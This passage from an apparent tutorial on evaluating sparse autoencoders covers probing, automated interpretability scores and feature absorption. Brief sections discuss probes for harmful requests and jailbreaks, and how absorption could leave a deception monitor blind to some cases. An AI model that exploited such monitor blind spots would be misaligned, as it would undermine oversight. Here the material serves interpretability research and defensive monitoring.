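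Suppose a task is to recognise news articles about sport, which make up half of the articles. The SAE has no latent for sport in general, only separate latents for football, basketball, tennis, cycling and swimming. These sports account for 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the sports articles. Each latent averages 1 on articles about its own sport and 0 on all other articles. The differences in step 3 are then 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the football latent ranks first.

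With $k$ = 1, the probe gets all the non-sports articles right but only 40% of the sports articles, for an accuracy of (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.70. Adding the basketball latent raises it to 0.80. With all five latents, accuracy is 1.00. (A logistic regression with weights of 10 and a bias of −5 would do this. It gives a probability of 0.993 if any of the five latents is at 1, and 0.007 if none is.)

A jump like this suggests feature splitting, where the SAE has captured everything about the concept that the task requires but divided it among several latents. A gap between $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 5 can also appear when the latents are only correlated with the concept. Suppose five latents each fire on 70% of sports articles and 30% of other articles, independently of one another. Perhaps one responds to numbers and another to people's names. A single latent gives an accuracy of 0.70, two are no better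 than one, and a majority vote of all five gives 0.84. Together they predict the label fairly well, although none of them represents a part of "sport".

An evaluator can tell these cases apart by where the latents fire. Split latents fire on separate parts of the positive class and rarely outside it, while weakly predictive latents fire on both classes. Feature absorption can also lower the score at $k$ = 1. SAEBench's absorption test uses k-sparse probing as one of its steps.

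A poor score at $k$ = 1 can also come from the way the procedure selects latents. The difference in means depends on how large a latent's values are as well as how often it fires. Suppose one latent has a value of 10 on a fifth of the positive texts, another has a value of 1 on 90% of them, and both are zero on all negative texts. Their differences are 2.0 and 0.9, so the procedure selects the first latent and gets an accuracy of 0.60, when the second would have reached 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues chose this selection rule because earlier work on neurons had found it about as good as more complex ones, so such cases are probably uncommon. For a concept that matters, it is still worth fitting a one-latent probe to each of the top hundred or so latents and choosing the best on validation data.

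### The sae-probes version

The original test barely distinguishes between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores for different architectures, widths and sparsities all fell within a narrow range. Gao and colleagues had already described their own similar score as quite noisy, even with 61 datasets.

SAEBench later added a second version, sae-probes, which builds on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the probe's weights. The evaluator chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training data, fitting the probe to the rest with several penalty strengths, and keeping the strength that works best on the held-back part.

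More datasets help because chance deviations average out. If the score on each dataset deviates independently by a typical amount $s$, the average over $n$ datasets deviates by about $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.45$s$ for five datasets and 0.09$s$ for 113. The real gain is smaller, because the original five datasets yield 35 tasks and many of the 113 resemble each other, including 21 about common two-word phrases such as "living room" and "credit card". Even so, a single latent that scores well by chance affects the average much less.

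Tuning the penalty matters because a fixed penalty can favour some SAEs over others. If two SAEs have latents that fire on exactly the same texts, but one SAE's values are half as large, its probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions and so incurs twice the penalty. Tuning by cross-validation can remove this disadvantage by weakening the penalty for that probe. Tuning also guards against overfitting when $k$ is large or labelled examples are few.

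Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable score in his audit and recommends both changes as a model for the rest of the suite. Since the new version introduced them together, his comparison can't show which matters more.

Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. With sae-probes, the Gemma Scope SAE above scores 0.76 at $k$ = 1 and 0.80 at $k$ = 5, so four extra latents add only 0.04, compared with 0.13 in the original version. Anyone who reports a sparse probing score should state which version it comes from.

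### Whether an SAE is the best detector

A high k-sparse probing score shows that a few latents carry a concept, but an ordinary probe on the model's activations might detect that concept just as well or better. The score alone therefore doesn't establish that an SAE is a good tool for detecting the concept.

There is a simple reason to expect this. In a ReLU SAE, the value of latent $i$ is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ whenever that is positive. A probe that uses only this latent on a single token answers "yes" when

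$$w_i \cdot x + b_i > t$$

for some threshold $t$ of at least zero. But this is itself a linear probe on the activation $x$, with weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i - t$. An ordinary linear probe could choose the same weights or any others, so a single latent can't separate the training examples better than the best linear probe does. An SAE can only have an advantage on new examples. An ordinary probe has to learn thousands of weights from the labelled data and may pick up accidental patterns. An SAE probe chooses from a list of ready-made directions, which may be less prone to such mistakes if the directions correspond to real concepts.

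Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea with Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B. Their probes could use 16 or 128 latents, far more than in SAEBench, and used only activations from the last token of each text. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The baselines were five standard methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. The evaluation simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data, and uses it on the test data. It compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. Choosing the method on validation data avoids the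 common mistake of picking the SAE that scores best on the test data. With enough SAEs, one of them will beat the baseline there by luck, but the practitioner could not know in advance which one.

This comparison only works if the validation data resemble the test data. When the two differed, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
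|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Practitioner's choice | Slightly lower AUC when available |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Practitioner's choice | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Practitioner's choice | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | Against logistic regression | No average gain |
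| Covariate shift | Test texts changed, for example by translation | Against logistic regression | Often worse |

Under standard conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. In the harder conditions, SAE probes scored best on the validation data for up to 40 datasets, but average performance on the test data still did not improve. The researchers repeated every condition except covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no advantage.

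An earlier study by Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using information from all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, taking each latent's maximum value over the text. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still saw only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins were due to the weaker baseline.

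One of the covariate shift tests shows that a latent can be narrower than it seems. A latent for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French. K-sparse probing on the original data would rate this an almost perfect latent for living rooms, and it took a test on other data to show that the latent detects English mentions of them.

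Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether newer SAE designs make better probes. They compared eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE, using SAEBench's dictionaries. Later designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction had clearly improved over the same period.

### Google DeepMind's results on harmful requests

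Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test, training probes to detect whether a user was asking a chat model for something harmful. They expected SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts, so they drew the test set from sources not used in training and included jailbreaks (phrases meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. The test set also contained harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

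An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

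Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. These too did significantly worse than probes on the original activations on unfamiliar prompts. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the reconstruction error, and no choice of latents could recover it.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative findings by other groups. The two probing studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But the studies used different tasks and reached the same conclusion, so a quirk of one dataset is much less likely to explain the result.

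The failure's implications for the dictionary are less clear, because a low k-sparse score is compatible with both explanations that Smith and colleagues offer. The SAE may have missed a concept that the model represents. Alternatively, "harmful intent" may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the linear probe combines many smaller concepts and the SAE should not have a latent for it.

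### The case for SAEs as tools of discovery

Sam Marks, one of the SAEBench researchers, disputed that these experiments measure the quality of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE with no reconstruction error might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary probes. The experiments test whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

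Other objections concern the design of the tests. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh's blog post summarising their 113-dataset study, argued there that even an ideal SAE could lose to an ordinary probe. The study used the same layer for every task. If the model has no feature for a concept at that layer, a perfect SAE has no latent for it either, but an ordinary probe can still combine many loosely related features. Some concepts may also consist of more features than the SAE probe is allowed to use. These objections weaken the studies as evidence about the quality of the dictionary. They give less reason to discount the results when choosing a detector, because anyone using an SAE that way would face the same obstacles.

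The most common defence of SAEs is that they are for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labels, so it can only find what the researcher already has in mind. Both studies contain examples. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that often disagreed with the labels and was frequently right when it did. Three language models later judged about a quarter of the labels in a sample to be wrong. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the most useful latents fired on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Smith and colleagues likewise used SAEs to find formatting differences that would have let their probes classify texts without detecting the intended concept.

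Even here, the SAE's advantage over simpler methods is modest. Kantamneni and colleagues later used ordinary logistic regression to find both problems, by looking at the sentences and tokens it scored highest. Subhash and Josh argue that the SAE made the work considerably easier because public tools for browsing latents already exist. They also expect the simpler method to miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third strongest, because a probe combines all cues into one direction while an SAE can list them separately. This is plausible, but sparse probing doesn't measure that benefit.

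A k-sparse score is useful for comparing how well different dictionaries concentrate known concepts in a few latents. Showing that an SAE is useful for detection requires comparing it with a well-tuned probe on the raw activations. To test whether it is useful for discovery, the evaluator can't supply the concepts in advance.

### The automated interpretability score

Automated interpretability comes closer to testing discovery because it requires no list of concepts. For each SAE, SAEBench randomly samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to judge them in two steps.

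In the description step, the language model receives passages in which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked. Some are the passages where the latent fires most strongly, and SAEBench draws the others at random, with a higher chance for stronger activations. The model then writes a short description, such as "references to basketball teams and players".

In the scoring step, the judge receives the description and 14 new, unmarked passages in random order. Ten are random, two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, and two come from the weighted draw. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the latent's score is the share of correct predictions. The SAE's score is the average of its latents' scores.

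Useless descriptions can score fairly high because of how the test set is composed. A rare latent probably fires on none of the ten random passages, so a judge who always answers "doesn't fire" gets 10 out of 14 right, a score of 0.71. The Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit scored 0.84, which is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score. Differences between SAEs have to fit into the narrow range between 0.71 and 1.

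The test is also too easy for descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on French recipes, but the description is "text in French". The judge correctly picks out the four passages where the latent fires, so the description gets full marks unless one of the ten random passages is in French and is not a recipe. If 1% of the corpus is French, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the random passages is French. Passages that nearly match the description would be a much harder test.

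A low score can also mean that the describing model wrote a poor description of a good latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". SAEBench's judge is a small model, and much stronger ones now exist, but changing it would make new scores incomparable with the published ones.

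### Why the score separates architectures poorly

Karvonen and colleagues report that earlier studies using this kind of score struggled to find statistically significant differences between SAE designs. For instance, Anthropic's researchers found that most variants performed about equally well, though better than the standard ReLU SAE. The score does distinguish SAEs from other ways of dividing up an activation, since Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above individual neurons and principal components in SAEBench.

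Besides having a narrow range, the score hides differences between latents when it averages over them. Smith and colleagues point out that every latent in the sample counts equally, no matter how often it fires. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 latents each fire on 30% of tokens and score 0.72, while the other 990 each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.90. The ordinary average is 0.90, but about three of the four latents active on a typical token belong to the poorly described group. Weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.76. Smith and colleagues therefore experimented with this kind of weighting.

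The weighted score better reflects what a researcher will see when looking at the active latents on a given token. It also depends more on the choice of text, because firing frequencies change from one corpus to another. A low weighted score does not always mean the SAE is flawed, since dense latents can reflect real directions in the model. Once the evaluator has scored the latents, reporting both averages takes no extra work.

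A more basic limitation is that each latent is scored separately. In the sports example, the latents for football, basketball, tennis, cycling and swimming would all be easy to describe, so the dictionary would get an excellent score even though it has no latent for sport. Splitting a concept into narrower ones may raise the score, because narrow concepts are often easier to describe. Sparse probing at $k$ = 1 would reveal the missing latent, which is a good reason to report the two scores together.

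### CE-Bench

Using a language model as judge also makes the score harder to reproduce, because its answers can vary between runs. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) propose *CE-Bench*, a test that needs no judge. They used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in each pair share a subject but differ sharply in perspective or context. The stories are fixed, so scoring a new SAE requires only the SAE and the model it was trained on.

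For each pair, the evaluator averages every latent's value over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Two further vectors follow from these:

$$C = |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad D = |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\mathrm{avg}}|$$

where $I_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs. After rescaling, the largest entry of $C$ is the contrastive score, which is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. The largest entry of $D$ is the independence score, which is high if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to this subject. The final score is the sum of the two minus 0.25 times a sparsity term, which lowers the score of SAEs with less sparse codes.

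Gulko and colleagues compared the results with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. The two tests gave the same SAE the better score in 77.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.71.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best match with the SAEBench scores. Without the sparsity term, the rank correlation was only 0.55. SAEBench's interpretability scores also tend to be higher for sparser codes, so subtracting a sparsity term would improve the match even if the stories contributed nothing. The comparison of architectures also leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, for which the researchers had no SAEBench scores.

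CE-Bench also does not test interpretability in the usual sense, because nobody checks whether a person could say what a latent represents. Each part of the score depends only on the most responsive latent. Two stories with different perspectives also differ in vocabulary, setting and tone, and a latent that reacts to any of these can earn a high score. CE-Bench is therefore most useful as a quick, repeatable check on SAEs with the same L0, where the sparsity term should make little difference to the ranking. If one of them scores higher, an evaluator still has to read the passages on which its latents fire.

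## Measuring feature absorption

In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some passages where it should, because a more specific latent carries the concept instead. Reading the passages on which a latent does fire shows whether it fires in the right places, but doesn't reveal these misses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. They also devised the first way to measure it, and SAEBench uses a revised version.

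### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption occurs when two features form a hierarchy, meaning that one (the child) never appears without the other (the parent). For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues prove that a sparsity penalty rewards absorption in this case.

Suppose the parent feature has direction $f_1$ and the child feature has direction $f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A token with only the parent has activation $f_1$, and a token with both has activation $f_1 + f_2$. The table compares two dictionaries, each with one latent for the parent and one for the child.

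| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Latent values on $f_1$ | Latent values on $f_1 + f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| With absorption | $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, but the absorbing dictionary uses only one latent for a token with both features, because the child latent's decoder direction already includes the parent feature. The dictionary's parent latent has encoder weights $f_1 - f_2$, so on $f_1 + f_2$ it computes 1 − 1 = 0 and does not activate.

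Suppose the parent is present on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%. Without absorption, the two latents add 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the SAE's L0. With absorption, the parent latent fires on only 20% of tokens, so they add 0.25. The L1 penalty also falls, but by less. The direction $f_1 + f_2$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so if training keeps decoder directions at length 1, the child latent needs a value of 1.41 to reconstruct $f_1 + f_2$. The average sum of latent values then falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Since the reconstruction error is zero either way, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss.

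Training can also get there in small steps. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with encoder weights $f_1 - \delta f_2$ for the parent latent and a decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$ for the child latent. The reconstruction stays exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{\mathrm{both}}$ is the share of tokens with both features and $p_{\mathrm{parent}}$ the share with only the parent, the average penalty from the two latents is

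$$p_{\mathrm{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\mathrm{parent}}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so every small move towards absorption lowers the loss. (The formula leaves decoder lengths free. If they stay at 1, the penalty falls more slowly but still at every step.)

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it also benefits from absorption, which frees one of its $k$ active latents to reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a BatchTopK SAE on synthetic data with 12 planted features.

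In a simpler simulation with four planted features, an SAE with four latents recovered all the features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing on tokens with the child, and the child's latent took on the parent's direction. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

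Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied, the parent latent still fired weakly beside the child latent, at 0.22 instead of 1.00, to correct the reconstruction. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent didn't fire. Absorption also occurs without a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at only 0.67 on tokens that had both.

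### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can name the word's first letter and a linear probe detects it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

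Latent 1085's decoder direction points partly towards "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction for S is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about the same amount of the letter direction to the reconstruction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, while ablating any other latent had little effect. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, so the model was using the part of the latent that points towards "starts with S".

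Latent 6510 would make a misleading detector of S words. Its strongest activations all look right, so a person who browses them will conclude that it tracks the letter S. Its failures are also systematic, so it can miss the same word every time, whereas a detector that missed a random 5% of S words would eventually catch most of them. Lowering the detection threshold doesn't help, because the latent's value on that word is zero. This is harmless for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues worry about latents that are supposed to track bias or deception. If a dictionary had a general latent for deception and a specific one for false invoices, a monitor that relied on the general latent could miss every false invoice.

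Absorption also interferes with edits. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the latent for a token's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different one. Even with the best SAEs, the edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain the failures, since switching off the main latent doesn't remove the letter if another latent encodes it.

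### The original measurement

First letters suit a test of absorption because the right answer is always known and each letter has thousands of possible children. Chanin and colleagues used tokens that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They put each token into a prompt that gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and asks for the next one. The measurement then works as follows:

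1. Train a logistic regression probe for each letter on the activations of 80% of the tokens. Use the remaining 20% for testing.
2. Find the main latents for the letter with k-sparse probing. Start with the best single latent, and add another whenever raising $k$ by one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires.
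4. For each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each active latent would weaken the model's answer. The strength of the answer is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25.
5. Count the token as absorbed if one latent's effect is larger than every other's by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
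6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and on 60 of those a single latent stands out in the ablation. The absorption rate is then 6%. The other 90 misses don't count, although some may be due to absorption by several latents at once.

Step 2 also measures feature splitting. In one SAE on layer 0, one latent represented lowercase "l" and another represented uppercase "L". Going from one latent to two raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, no added latent raised the score by as much as 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would distinguish the two cases, so the researchers chose 0.03, the middle of that range. They don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents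 are easy to recognise and a user may even prefer them separate.

The threshold also separates splitting from absorption. Suppose a main latent never fires wrongly and catches 90% of a letter's tokens, giving an F1 of 0.947. If a more specific latent covers another 5%, the F1 rises by 0.027 and that latent can count as absorbing. If it covers another 8%, the F1 rises by 0.043 and it becomes one of the main latents. The absorption rate therefore consists of many small gaps in the main latents' coverage, because a latent that fills a large gap is recorded as a split.

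In the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption was more common in the wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Both results fit the mechanism. A wider dictionary has room for more latents that respond to single words, and each can absorb a letter's feature. A lower L0 increases the benefit of leaving a latent inactive. The researchers found no obvious pattern across layers, but large differences between letters. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

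Choosing a different L0 doesn't solve the problem. At low L0, the best latent for a letter rarely fired on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. At high L0, it missed few right tokens but fired on many wrong ones. The F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but even there no SAE latent matched the probe. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because the best L0 differed between letters, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0.

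The ablation step makes the measurement strict but limits the layers where it works. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention heads copy the first letter from the token being tested to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Ablating a latent at the original token after that point changes almost nothing, even if the latent carries the letter, so the measurement covers only layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. It also counts absorption only when one absorbing latent dominates and the main latents don't activate at all, so Chanin and colleagues regard its result as an underestimate.

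### SAEBench's version

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues wanted a score that works at every layer and captures partial absorption, which they had often seen when inspecting latents by hand. They kept the probes and the method for finding main latents but replaced the ablation with a projection. For a latent with value $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the projection onto the probe direction $p$ is $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$, the amount of "starts with S" that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues had already outlined this change in their appendix.

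A test token counts towards absorption if it meets three conditions. First, the probe must classify its first letter correctly. Second, the main latents must account for less of the letter direction than the activation $x$ contains:

$$\sum_{i \in S_{\mathrm{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p \;<\; x \cdot p$$

Third, other latents must make up for at least a minimum share $\tau_{\mathrm{pa}}$ of it:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\mathrm{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{x \cdot p} \;\geq\; \tau_{\mathrm{pa}}$$

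The set $S_{\mathrm{abs}}$ contains the absorbing latents. To be in it, a latent needs a positive projection and a cosine similarity with the probe of at least $\tau_{\mathrm{ps}}$. If more than $A_{\max}$ latents qualify, only those with the largest projections count. The token's score is the absorbing latents' share of the total:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{\mathrm{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{\mathrm{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{\mathrm{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

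Suppose the activation of "short" has a projection of 9, of which the main latents contribute 2 and the absorbing latents contribute 6. The token qualifies because the main latents contribute less than 9, and its score is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The original measurement wouldn't count this token, because a main latent still fires.

The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, with tokens that fail the second or third condition scored as 0. If three other tokens score 0, 0 and 0.05, the average of the four is 0.20. Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the score, so that higher is better, as in their other tests. This SAE would appear at 0.80. Other papers plot the absorption score itself, so readers have to check whether higher or lower values are better.

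Two of the filters in these conditions have no effect by default. SAEBench sets $\tau_{\mathrm{pa}}$ to 0, which any set of positive projections satisfies, and $\tau_{\mathrm{ps}}$ to −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity. It also sets $A_{\max}$ to the dictionary size, which leaves the number of absorbing latents uncapped. In effect, every latent outside the main group counts as absorbing if it fires and points even slightly in the probe's direction.

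Many unrelated latents will overlap slightly with the probe direction by chance. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, since $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$. Suppose an activation's projection onto the probe direction is 10 and the main latents contribute 9. Five unrelated latents, each with a value of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.02, add another 1. The token then scores 0.10, although no latent has absorbed anything. If the main latents had contributed slightly more than 10, the score would have been 0. The default score can therefore include accidental overlap, which grows with the number of active latents.

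Accidental overlap is unlikely to explain the main trend, because it should raise the score at high L0, where absorption is lower. It could matter more when the difference between two SAEs is small. To check, an evaluator can set $\tau_{\mathrm{pa}}$ to a value such as 0.4, which removes tokens like the one above, and see whether the ranking stays the same.

### How well the score measures absorption

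The 26 letters are a narrow sample of a language model's concepts, because they are all of the same kind and each forms a strict hierarchy with the words that begin with it. An SAE that handles spelling well might still have gaps in its latents for professions or emotions. The test also depends on the model representing first letters clearly. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M on this and other tests with labelled concepts, and they suspect that such a small model represents the concepts only weakly. The absorption score of an SAE for a very small model may therefore reveal little about the SAE.

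Replacing the ablation with a projection adds another uncertainty, because a latent can point along the probe's direction without the model using that component. Ablation showed that the model did use it in the case of latent 1085, but SAEBench doesn't check this for any latent.

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (August 2026), the blogger kubadvorak compared the two approaches on a different property, whether a token begins with a capital letter. A variant of the projection test, which looks for a single dominant latent outside the main group, found one on 12% of 130 tokens. When random directions replaced the probe's direction, the figure was 3%. The ablation test found no absorption on 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B or on 273 in Gemma-2-9B.

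Neither the model's accuracy nor the choice of layer explains why the ablation test didn't find absorption for capitalisation. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and at the same layer the test found absorption for spelling at a rate of 4.5%. It still found some when kubadvorak made the spelling task harder, until the model was right only about 90% of the time. The SAE may spread capitalisation over several latents, so that no single latent acts as the substitute.

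The result is weak evidence that SAEBench overstates absorption. Nobody has reviewed it, and it covers one property, one family of models and one collection of SAEs. The 12% and 3% correspond to about 16 and 4 tokens, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly. SAEBench's default score could also behave differently, because it is an average share and doesn't require a dominant latent. But even on spelling, one comparison on Gemma Scope SAEs gave absorption rates of about 60% with the projection test and between 1% and 3% with the ablation test. Part of this gap is due to the ablation test's stricter conditions. Absorption rates from the two methods are not comparable, so any reported rate has to be accompanied by the method used.

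The ablation test also has a weakness, because its result depends on how well the model performs the task. In kubadvorak's experiments, the measured absorption for spelling rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, with no change to the SAE. The projection test's result hardly changed. A claim about absorption is most convincing when both tests agree in the early and middle layers, where both work. For an SAE intended as a detector, Chanin and colleagues prefer to count only tokens on which the main latents do not fire at all, because a weakly firing latent can still be detected.

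### Matryoshka training and feature hedging

Among the seven architectures in SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs have the best absorption scores, and greater width worsens those scores only slightly. This is because their training loss requires the innermost group of latents to reconstruct every activation on its own. Suppose the parent latent is in this group and the child latent is in a later one. If the parent latent doesn't fire on a token with the activation $f_1 + f_2$, the inner group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the parent latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now increases the inner group's reconstruction error on every token that has both features.

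Matryoshka training discourages absorption only if the parent and the child are in different groups. If they are in the same group, every reconstruction in the loss includes both or neither, so absorption lowers the loss as much as before. The method therefore reduces absorption without eliminating it.

It can also cause a different problem, feature hedging, which Chanin and co-authors described in a 2025 paper. When a dictionary has too few latents for a set of correlated features, a latent for one feature can include part of another, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the two features from the start of the section, with the parent again on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it to about $0.97f_1 + 0.23f_2$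 reduces the error to 0.038, the lowest possible value with one latent, but the latent now adds a little of "short" to every word that starts with S.

Absorption happens when pressure for sparsity makes the child's latent take on the parent's direction. Hedging is almost the reverse. The parent's latent takes on part of the child's direction because the SAE is under pressure to reconstruct accurately with too few latents. The innermost group of a Matryoshka SAE is under this pressure because it is a small dictionary that has to reconstruct the whole input.

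The absorption score can't detect hedging. A hedged latent for the letter S still fires on all S words and still points mostly along the probe's direction, so it gets a good score. A Matryoshka SAE's low absorption is good evidence that its general latents have fewer gaps, but it doesn't show that their directions are free of components from other features.

### Tree SAE and C2R

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. It arranges the latents in layers and assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or none. A latent with a parent can fire only if its parent does. If the latent for "short" has "starts with S" as its parent, full absorption between the two is impossible, because silencing the parent would also silence the child. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss also requires the earlier layers to reconstruct the activation by themselves.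 Latents that stop firing during training are periodically assigned new parents.

Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents, trained on GPT-2 small at L0 values from 32 to 80, had similar absorption to Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed better than both. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the four designs but more absorption than TopK SAEs, so better reconstruction doesn't imply less absorption.

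Cao and colleagues say the main drawback of the rigid structure is a large number of dead latents, although in one test, moving latents to new parents brought the dead share close to zero. The rule about parents can also allow some absorption, because a parent only has to fire above zero. In one Tree SAE, a latent for expressions of time such as "today" fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", and the standard method for finding hierarchies identified a latent for political words as its child. A parent that fires this weakly satisfies the rule but contributes almost nothing, as in partial absorption.

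C2R, short for cross-sample consistency regularisation, leaves the SAE's structure alone and adds a term to the loss. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that ordinary sparsity penalties favour absorption because they treat each token separately. Their term looks at a whole batch of tokens. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

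$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left( \|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2 \right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or 0 if it is negative) and $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s values across the batch.

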